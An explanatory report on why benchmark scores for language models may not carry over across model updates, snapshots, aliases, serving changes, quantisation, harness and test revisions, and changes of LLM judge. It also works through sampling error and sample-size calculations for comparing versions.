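# Whether benchmark results carry over across model updates, snapshots and fine-tunes

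## What it means for a test result to carry over to another version

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers, buyers and researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Providers retrain them, alter the software that runs them and withdraw old releases, often within a year or two. A benchmark score belongs to the release that someone tested, but people also rely on it when they use the next release, or a copy that a customer has trained further on its own data. Manufacturers make a similar inference when they test a few units from a batch made to one design and accept the rest. With models, whether the inference is sound depends on what changed and on which part of the old result people need.

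GOV.UK Chat, for example, is a chatbot that the British Government Digital Service (GDS) built to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and similar topics from official guidance. In March 2026, GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* put the accuracy of its answers at 90%, up from 76% in the earliest measurement. A product manager added in the comments that the team had tested a range of models and chosen the most accurate one that answered quickly enough. GDS's *DSIT*, the public record of the tool dated 7 October 2025, gives the model's full identifier, which is for the 14 May 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GDS accessed it through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

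According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platform on 15 June 2026 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. The model remained available on Bedrock until 14 October, and AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* now states that requests to it fail.

It is unclear whether the 90% figure describes GOV.UK Chat running on Sonnet 5.5, or even whether it described Chat running on Sonnet 4. The March post credits "Anthropic's Claude models" without giving a version, and GDS had built the system so that it could move to newer models. The figure also depends on more than the model, because Chat searches about 100,000 pages of guidance, passes what it finds to the model, and filters the answer before a user sees it.

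GDS was bound to notice the withdrawal, because requests to the old model fail. The change was easier to miss for some of Microsoft's customers. When Microsoft retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its cloud on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved Standard-plan deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that plan. Microsoft's policy is to make a replacement available for testing on another plan about 90 days ahead. Customers can switch off the automatic upgrade, but then their deployment stops working on the retirement date.

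### The basic terms

A version is a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs, together with the settings under which the provider offers it. A snapshot is a version that the provider has fixed under a unique identifier, such as a dated name. OpenAI's model reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent.

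An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can point to a different version over time. A request to "gpt-5.6" goes to the model gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation.

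Developers save a model's weights at many points during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. They often test checkpoints before the released version exists, so a published score can belong to weights that no customer ever uses. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, such as a company's own support tickets. It has its own weights, but according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers can run a fine-tune on OpenAI's platform only until OpenAI deprecates the base model.

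Users reach the weights through a serving stack, which consists of the software, the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words). Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the identifier and weights stay fixed, and warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Testers use a harness, a program that presents a model with items (the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark), gives it tools and scores its answers.

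### Four results that might carry over

Suppose GDS repeats its test with Sonnet 5.5 and announces that the old result still holds. GDS could mean that the score is still 90%. It could mean that the ranking is the same, with Chat still scoring higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, as GDS first reported. If GDS had set a pass mark of, say, 85%, it could mean that Chat still passes. Or it could mean that Chat gets exactly the same questions right as before.

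Getting the same result on every item is the strictest of these. If that happens, the score stays the same, and so does any verdict against an unchanged pass mark. The reverse isn't true, since a fall from 90% to 86% changes the score but not the verdict if both scores are above the pass mark. Rankings depend partly on other models, so a competitor's update can change a ranking even if the tested model stays the same.

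An invented test of ten items shows how far the score and the items can come apart.

| Items | Topic | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Tax | right | wrong |
| 4–7 | Benefits | right | right |
| 8–10 | Visas | wrong | right |
| Score | | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both versions score 7, but the new one gets all the tax questions wrong. A buyer who looks only at the total will miss this change, which matters to anyone who wanted the chatbot for tax questions. Items 1 to 3 are negative flips, meaning the old version answered them correctly and the new one answers them wrongly.

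If the new version gains *g* items and loses *l* items out of *n*, the score changes by (*g* − *l*)/*n*, so equal gains and losses leave it unchanged. When both versions score a fraction *a*, the losses cannot exceed *a* or 1 − *a* of the items, whichever is smaller, because the old version must have answered the lost items correctly and an equal number of gained items incorrectly. The example in the table reaches this limit, which is three items. For a system that scores 90% on a thousand questions, the limit is 100. An unchanged high score is therefore more informative about individual items than an unchanged score near 50%, where the result on every item could have changed.

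Models choose their words partly at random, so the same version may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A single change from right to wrong after an update may therefore be noise, and a version's behaviour on an item is better described as its probability of answering correctly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of three upgrades among OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, tested each model 50 times on each of 900 public benchmark items and compared the shifts in probability with those that chance alone would produce.

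Which of the four results matters depends on the use. A buyer choosing between suppliers can accept a changed score if the ranking stays the same. The ranking and the average are of little use to an engineer whose software relies on a model to fill in one particular form correctly.

### What goes into a difference between two scores

When someone tests an old version, later tests a new one and subtracts, the result is a sum of four parts:

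observed difference = change in the weights + change in the serving stack + change in the test + sampling error

One way to define the parts exactly is to imagine changing one thing at a time. Suppose the old version would average 70% over many repetitions of the test. With the new weights on the old serving stack and the old test, the average rises to 73%, so the weights contribute 3 points. Switching to the new serving stack lowers it to 72%, a contribution of −1. The test's maintainers have also corrected some faulty items, and the average on the corrected test is 77%, which adds 5. If the old version happened to score exactly its average and the new version scored a point above its own, the observed scores are 70% and 78%, a difference of 8 points. People who say "the model improved" usually mean only the 3 points from the weights.

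Changes to a test can shift a score by several points even when the model stays the same. WorkBench, a benchmark for AI agents doing office tasks, was released in 2024 and later corrected. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested the same GPT-4 model on both editions, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. Anyone who compares a newer model's 2026 score with one from 2024 risks crediting the model with eight points that came from the corrections. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, guards against this by numbering the releases of the test itself. It treats a score as comparable only with scores from the same release, or from later releases that added models without changing the scoring.

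Sampling error can also be larger than readers of leaderboards might expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried different prompts and settings with one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same prompt and settings varied about as much. The standard error measures how much a score would vary over repeated tests.

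The serving stack is harder to isolate from outside. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models as essay graders. It reached all of them through one hosted platform, so it attributes each difference to the weights and serving stack together. To separate the two, a tester would have to download the weights of both versions and run them on the same machine with the same software, which is impossible for most commercial models.

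A customer who plans to use the same weights through a different provider needs to know how the first two parts divide, but one who will use exactly the service that was tested gets both together and may not care.

The parts always add up to the total, but their sizes can depend on the order in which one imagines the changes. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold, the software in a harness that gives a model its tools and instructions, affects weaker models more. A new harness may therefore raise the old weights' score by more than the new weights' score, so its effect has no single value. Similarly, the eight points on WorkBench are the effect of the corrections on GPT-4, and a stronger model may have gained more or fewer points from them.

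*Version Drift*, an essay on evaluation practice, sorts the causes a little differently, into drift of the model, its configuration, the pipeline around it and the evaluation. Configuration and pipeline both fall under the serving stack in this report, if the stack includes the document search of an application like GOV.UK Chat. The essay advises outside testers to report what changed under stated conditions and not to name a cause they cannot observe. This advice applies to GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90%. GDS credits both the work of its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The 14-point gain is therefore a result for the whole system, and nobody outside GDS can tell how much of it came from Claude.

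### Kinds of update

One would expect an old result to hold better after a small update than a large one. The smallest updates change only precision or serving. The provider keeps the trained model but runs it on different hardware or software, or rounds its numbers more coarsely to cut costs. A minor update goes further and introduces new weights within the same generation, as with the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. A new generation, such as GPT-5.1 after GPT-4o, usually brings new training data and methods, and often a new design.

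Fine-tunes come last because they fit the scale worst. Fine-tuning may change the weights much less than a new generation does, but it aims at a particular purpose, and someone other than the original developer often does it. It can also use anywhere from a few hundred examples to a few million, so the label "fine-tune" alone gives little idea of how large the change is.

Labels can mislead about the other kinds too. A buyer who follows Anthropic's recommendation to move from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 skips three releases (4.5, 4.6 and 5) in one switch. The effects of a serving change may not be small, either. Epoch AI got different scores when it ran the same open models through different providers, partly because some providers cut answers off early.

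There is little direct evidence on whether bigger updates change more results. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of two small open models item by item and counted the items whose chance of a correct answer changed by more than repeated sampling would explain. A minor update to Llama changed 21% of items, and a generational update to Qwen changed 28%. The larger update changed more items, as expected, but the gap is modest. It could just as easily reflect differences between the developers, because the comparison includes only one update of each kind, each from a different developer.

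In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay graders' scoring changed more with the smaller version update than with the larger one, contrary to the expected order. A standard measure of scoring agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 between 4.5 and 4.6. The hosting platform may account for some of this. Either way, the size of an update is a rough guide to how much of an old result carries over, and it needs checking against evidence for the result in question.

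## What else can change between two tests: the served system, the test and the judge

A score can change even when nobody has retrained the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, without changing the model names, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. It recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations, because a score from before the fix may come from a system it no longer offers. In March it had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4, eight days after that model's release, and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

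A score can also shift when the tester uses a corrected benchmark, a new harness or an updated LLM judge (a language model that grades the answers).

### Which version a name leads to

Pinning a model means requesting a specific snapshot so that a later test uses the same weights. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about this. It says that it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, although the serving stack can change, and that any updated version gets a new identifier. It used to offer aliases ending in "-latest", such as claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, but even then it recommended dated identifiers for production software.

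Google divides its Gemini names into four kinds. A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to one model, which "usually" doesn't change. Preview and experimental names point to models that Google may withdraw at short notice. A "latest" name can point to a stable, preview or experimental version. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed gemini-flash-latest to it, according to a copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google Cloud has its own auto-updated aliases, which always point to the latest stable model. A tester who records only "the latest Gemini Flash" therefore omits both the version and the rule by which it changes.

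OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and had moved it to a different model four times by 7 October. It also changed which model the alias follows. Until June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model, and since August it has pointed to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers. The model behind a name can change even when the name includes a version number. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March and pointed it to a newer model on 16 March. On 28 May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing the name, and announced the update in its ChatGPT release notes (OpenAI, 2026).

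OpenAI lists its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, under a single undated identifier, gpt-6-astra. The list includes both snapshots and aliases, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether gpt-6-astra is a snapshot or an alias.

Even with a true snapshot, an upgrade can change the tester's settings without the tester choosing to. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it set the default reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) to medium and changed how the model handles images when a customer hasn't specified the level of detail. Anyone who leaves these settings blank in both tests may be comparing different settings as well as different models.

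In other cases the old settings are no longer available. GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning effort set to "none", doesn't accept custom values for temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), and can use tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. If a company tested an earlier model at temperature zero through the older interface, it can't run the same test on Astra. The interface can affect scores a good deal. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from using the Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between two interfaces on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

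### Models tested before release

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

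OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it sold in April was a different model from the preview tested in December, that it used less computation than the preview at every setting, and that it had been tuned for chat and product use. The fall of 23 points or more therefore reflects both different weights and less computation per answer, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case, also from April 2025. At launch, Meta advertised the model's second-place result on LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. The entry was an "experimental chat version" with different weights from those Meta released for download. LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

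Both gaps were found because someone tested the released model separately. For o3, the benchmark's maintainers did this within days, but most benchmark results on early versions are never checked this way.

### Serving faults and audits of endpoints

Users of Anthropic's Claude complained about worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic later traced the problem to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could make the software drop the most probable next word.

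The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's Bedrock, where GOV.UK Chat used the same model, it peaked at 0.18%. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again. Two customers who tested the same snapshot on the same day could therefore have got different results, if one's requests were routed correctly and most of the other's were not. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

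Serving effects are easier to see with open models, since several companies may run the same published weights. In Epoch AI's comparison of providers, the causes of differing scores included cut-off answers, requests refused because of rate limits, and empty answers. When Epoch AI accessed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning setting was not passed on, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

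Part of the gap between providers comes from how Epoch AI scored failed requests in this experiment. It tried each one up to three times and then marked the item wrong, so a customer whose software keeps retrying might see smaller differences. On its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally withholds a score until there are no errors. Providers also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3, and evaluators tend to test new models first.

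*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check endpoints without any benchmark score. An auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the observed difference is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffles, the endpoint is not producing the same distribution of answers as the reference.

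Of 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 failed the test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those from Meta's weights. A failure means only that the answers differ, so some of those endpoints may have been just as accurate as Meta's weights, or more so. The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT-6 Astra. For those models, an auditor can compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, if someone saved them. That can reveal a change but can't establish which version was intended.

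### How lower precision can change answers

A provider may also deliberately change the model's weights by quantising them, which means storing them at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value, usually after scaling the weights in small groups. These small rounding errors slightly shift the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

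A small shift in probabilities from rounding makes no difference to a question on which the model strongly prefers one option. But if the model gives option A a probability of 41% and option B 40%, and always picks the likelier one, a small shift can reverse its choice. The model then gets the question wrong if A is correct and right if B is correct. Because rounding does not depend on which option is correct, mild quantisation tends to produce changes in both directions.

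On a test of 1,000 questions, a model might be almost undecided between the right answer and a wrong one on 60, leaning the right way on 30 of them. If rounding reverses a third of the choices on each side, the model loses ten items and gains ten, so the score stays the same although 20 answers have changed. With coarser rounding, the model also loses questions it used to answer comfortably, and the average falls. Longer answers are more likely to change because each word depends on those before it, so one reversed choice early on can change the rest of the text.

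In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after compression and found that many answers switched between right and wrong even where accuracy was nearly equal. A provider can therefore truthfully report that quantisation has not lowered its benchmark scores, while a customer finds that the model now gets a particular form or calculation wrong.

### Changes to the harness and the benchmark

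On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported 62.7% with its Standard harness, which treats every provider's model alike. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context (the text it has available while working). This 37-point gap is larger than most differences between one model and its successor.

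ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models. The higher one may be closer to what customers get when they use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Both are fair results, but subtracting an older model's Standard score from Astra's 99.9% would attribute the harness's contribution to the new weights. Epoch AI found smaller but still considerable effects on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness's tools and instructions made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model.

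Testers don't always run the whole benchmark, either. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 334 of those 477 tasks scores 70%. On the full set it could score anywhere from 67%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71%, if it solved them all.

Benchmark maintainers also correct their tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier originally had 50 problems and now has 43. A model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have earned the point only after the correction.

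The research organisation METR estimates models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A fix in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. In its January table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which a 20% cut would reduce to 256. Someone who compares an older model's value from the January table with a newer model's value from after the fix may therefore underestimate the progress between them.

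Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made benchmark tests for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Like AusClinBench, it uses version numbers to guard against such mix-ups. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that each task has a version such as 3-A, which the software records in the log of every run. The number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new time limit, prompt or scoring rule. The letter changes when only the commands for starting the test are different, and scores from before and after remain comparable.

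The guide illustrates this with MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Version 4-B, dated 26 February 2026, extended the time limit for each task to six minutes, which could help any model that had been running out of time. The scores below are the guide's own and serve only as an illustration.

| Model | Task version 3 | Task version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

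If a tester ran GPT-4o before the upgrade and GPT-5 after it, the apparent gain would be 4.6 points (95.5 minus 90.9). When both models are run on the same version, the gain is only 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on the version. All these gaps are smaller than the sampling error of the runs, and the guide advises treating such differences as noise.

To make the comparison fair, the tester can run the old model on the new task version or the new model on the old one. The first is impossible once the provider withdraws the old model, and the second is impossible if the old test no longer works. For example, an earlier revision of MLE-bench dropped a whale-recognition competition because it had become unavailable. Both options can eventually be lost, leaving the tester with only the stored answers.

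Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has a scheme that makes more use of stored answers. Its *Continuous Benchmarks* sorts changes to tasks into three levels. After a patch, which has no meaningful effect on scores, the maintainers keep the old results. After a minor change, which affects only the scoring program, they regrade the saved work. They rerun the agents only after a major change, which affects the environment in which the agents work. The maintainers therefore don't have to repeat every run for a new edition, and a withdrawn model can stay in the comparison as long as the tasks it was tested on have had no major change.

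These version numbers depend on the maintainers' judgement about what affects a score. They also cover only the test, so if the provider changes the serving stack between two runs of task version 4-B, the version in both logs will still be 4-B.

### When the LLM judge changes

Many benchmarks now use a second language model, the judge, to grade answers that a simple program can't score, and the judge gets updates too. If it becomes stricter between two tests, the tested model appears to have got worse.

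*LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 comparison of essay graders, shows how large such shifts can be. Its author registered the hypotheses in advance, then had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs made up of an older and a newer version from the same provider.

| Judge update | Change in average grade | Correlation with human grades, before and after |
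|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five changes in the average grade were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet line. The correlation with human grades barely changed. Correlation measures whether two graders put essays in roughly the same order, not how strict they are. A school that had chosen Sonnet 4.5 for its correlation would have seen that correlation rise slightly after switching to 4.6, while its students' average grade fell by 133 points.

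The study's measure of scoring agreement partly reflects strictness, and the author tested whether each update had left it the same to within 0.02. None of the five updates passed. In four cases the agreement had demonstrably changed, although for Opus the change was close to the margin. For Llama the estimate was too imprecise to show either equivalence or a difference.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who used one main set of grading instructions. The human grades came from essay-practice websites, and their uncertain quality weakens the correlations more than the changes in average grade. Both versions of a judge graded the same essays, so the human grades cancel out when the two averages are compared.

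Testers can correct for a change in strictness if they notice it. In the study, adjusting each version against 100 human-graded essays removed the spurious 133-point fall on average, and any single adjustment came within about 13 points of the right value 95% of the time. Regrading 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, the Opus shift, took about 100 essays.

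In a second study, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) looked at individual grades. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and counted the negative flips, treating the human grade as correct.

When the prompt asked directly for a grade, updating from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced negative flips on 2.3% of the query-passage pairs, and updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini produced them on 28.0%. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its own results rule that out. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on about 58% of pairs and GPT-5 Mini on about 37%, a fall of 21 points. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered agreement by at most 16 points. As a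 share of all pairs, 28.0% means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the pairs GPT-4o Mini had got right. For the Gemini update, that share is about 5%.

The Gemini update was the most recent in a series of small updates. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Flash within three and a half months, and Yu and colleagues found fewer flips in the later updates. If Google followed its alias policy, a tester who used gemini-flash-latest as a judge would have had four different judges in that time.

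Some of the 2.3% may be noise. When the researchers repeated the Gemini runs three times, overall accuracy hardly varied, but they don't report how many individual grades changed between repeats. The 28.0% is much too large for noise to explain.

The prompt mattered as much as the size of the update. Yu and colleagues also tried a rubric, in which the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions and the ratings determine the grade. With the rubric, negative flips between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini fell to 11.5%, and the newer model was more accurate. But from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the rubric raised negative flips from 4.8% to 11.5%. A judge's reliability across an update with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with another.

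The researchers then asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain the flips within the Gemini Flash family. With the rubric, its most common explanation, given for a third of the flips, was that the newer version had marked barely relevant passages as completely irrelevant. That would fit the shifts in strictness among the essay graders. The evidence is tentative, though, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the judges under study, and the researchers checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 flips by hand.

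Neither study measured how changing the judge affects a benchmark score, and they covered essays and search results rather than AI models' answers. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that judges tend to favour text from their own model family. If a tester replaces a GPT judge with a Claude judge while comparing two versions of Claude, both versions may score higher with the new judge. The new version will then seem to have improved if only its answers went to that judge. Grading the old version's stored answers with the new judge removes most of this problem, but the judge may still prefer the style of the version closest to itself.

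### What to record

A later tester can allow for these changes only if the original report is detailed enough. *Version Drift* proposes an "identity record" for every published evaluation. Adapted to the cases above, it would contain at least the following:

- **The model.** The exact identifier, the provider and hosting platform, the dates of the test, and whether the identifier is a snapshot or an alias. For an alias, the version it led to, if the provider discloses it.
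- **The settings.** The system prompt, reasoning effort, temperature, limit on answer length, tools and interface, including any settings left at their defaults. If the prompt is confidential, a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the text) lets the tester prove later that it hasn't changed.
- **The test.** The versions of the benchmark and harness, the items actually run, the number of attempts at each, and the treatment of errors and timeouts.
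- **The judge.** Its identifier, prompt and settings, and a sample of answers that people have graded too.
- **The outputs.** Every answer, stored with the identifier of its item.

Even a complete record can't reveal a serving fault that occurred on the day of the test. To catch such faults, the essay study sent the same twelve essays to every judge at temperature zero at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection, and would have halted if the grades had changed. The check found that Claude Sonnet 4 had stopped answering because the hosting platform had classed it as a legacy model and begun to refuse the author's requests.

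The outputs take the most space and are the easiest part to neglect, but they are the only part that nobody can recreate once a model is no longer available. They are safer outside the provider's own tools, which can be withdrawn. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring its Evals platform, where customers ran their tests. GDS can no longer put new questions to Claude Sonnet 4 through Bedrock, but if it kept the answers from its tests, it can still have them regraded by the same people or judge it uses for Sonnet 5.5.

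## How sampling error limits comparisons between versions

Suppose a model answers 325 of 500 benchmark items correctly, a score of 65%. After an update, the new version scores 68% on the same items, with the same harness, settings and judge. The 3-point gain may still be luck. Both scores would probably have been slightly different if the versions had answered the items a second time, or if the benchmark had contained 500 other items of the same kind.

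### The standard error of a score

A score's standard error reflects both kinds of luck. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* independent items correctly, then

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 65% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an unlimited number of items would give, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 69%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the number of items is under the square root.

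These are textbook formulas, but model developers rarely applied them to benchmarks before *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explained how. If two scores come from separate sets of items, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points. Two equally good versions would score 3 or more points apart about a third of the time. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the company could call the gain statistically significant only if it reached nearly 6 points.

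### Comparing versions on the same items

The company can estimate the difference more precisely than this because both versions answered the same 500 items. In a paired comparison, each item counts +1 if only the new version got it right, −1 if only the old version did, and 0 otherwise. Items that are easy for both versions, or too hard for both, then add nothing to the noise.

Say the new version gained 40 items (8%) and lost 25 (5%). The average difference is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, the same 3 points as before. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares, 0.08 + 0.05, minus the square of their average, 0.03². The paired standard error is therefore

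√((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²)/500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

Pairing has nearly halved the standard error without any extra testing. The gain is now 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, and its 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. The company can't quite rule out that nothing changed, but it can't rule out a gain of 6 points either, so it would be wrong to report that the versions perform equally. If it only needs to know that the new version isn't worse by more than some margin, it can use a non-inferiority test.

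The flip rates in this example are realistic. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* used 500 items from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. The average score rose from 63.4% for GPT-5.4 to 65.7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 8.2% of the items and reliably worse on 5.0%. These are changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of a correct answer, estimated from 50 answers per version. When each version answers only once, chance adds further flips, so the paired standard error is probably larger than 1.6 points.

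Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For the company, this would mean 2.1 points, which corresponds to flips on about 23% of items. This rule is useful when a developer publishes only total scores. However, it comes from comparing many kinds of models, and Wang expects less noise between closely related ones.

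### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*δ*²

items, where *δ* is the true change and *v* is the variance of the item differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the true change is 2 points and 13% of items flip as before (7.5% gained and 5.5% lost), *v* is about 0.13, and the company needs 7.85 × 0.13/0.02², or about 2,500 items.

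The requirement grows in proportion to the share of items that flip. The figures below are for scores near 65%.

| Case | Items that flip | Standard error with 500 items | Items needed to detect a 2-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's two versions | 13% | 1.6 points | 2,500 |
| Wang's rule of thumb | 23% | 2.1 points | 4,500 |
| Two models whose results are unrelated | 46% | 3.0 points | 8,900 |

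The last row also applies when the versions answer separate sets of items, and each version then needs 8,900 of its own.

With only 500 items and 13% flips, the company would detect a true 2-point gain about 24% of the time. When it did, it would overestimate the gain, because only a measured gain of about 3.2 points or more is significant. A company that announces only significant gains from small tests will therefore tend to exaggerate them. The smallest change that a 500-item test could detect with 80% power is 4.5 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with the same flip rate, it is about 7 points.

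Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where its own assumptions give 1/12, and correcting this lowers the requirement to about 730. With either variance, detecting a 2-point difference takes more than twice as many questions as detecting a 3-point difference, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

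### Answers, items and training runs

Adding items is expensive, and an old benchmark can't always be extended. Each version can instead answer the same items several times, but how much this helps depends on where the noise comes from.

Let *x* be a version's probability of answering a particular item correctly. A single answer to that item has variance *x*(1 − *x*), and the probabilities themselves differ between items because some are harder. With *n* items and *K* answers to each, the variance of the score is

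(variance of *x* across items + average of *x*(1 − *x*)/*K*)/*n*

Extra answers per item reduce only the second term, while extra items reduce both. In an example from Miller, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6 for a single answer. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Two runs of the same version would disagree on a third of the items in this example, so a comparison based on single answers would show many flips even without an update.

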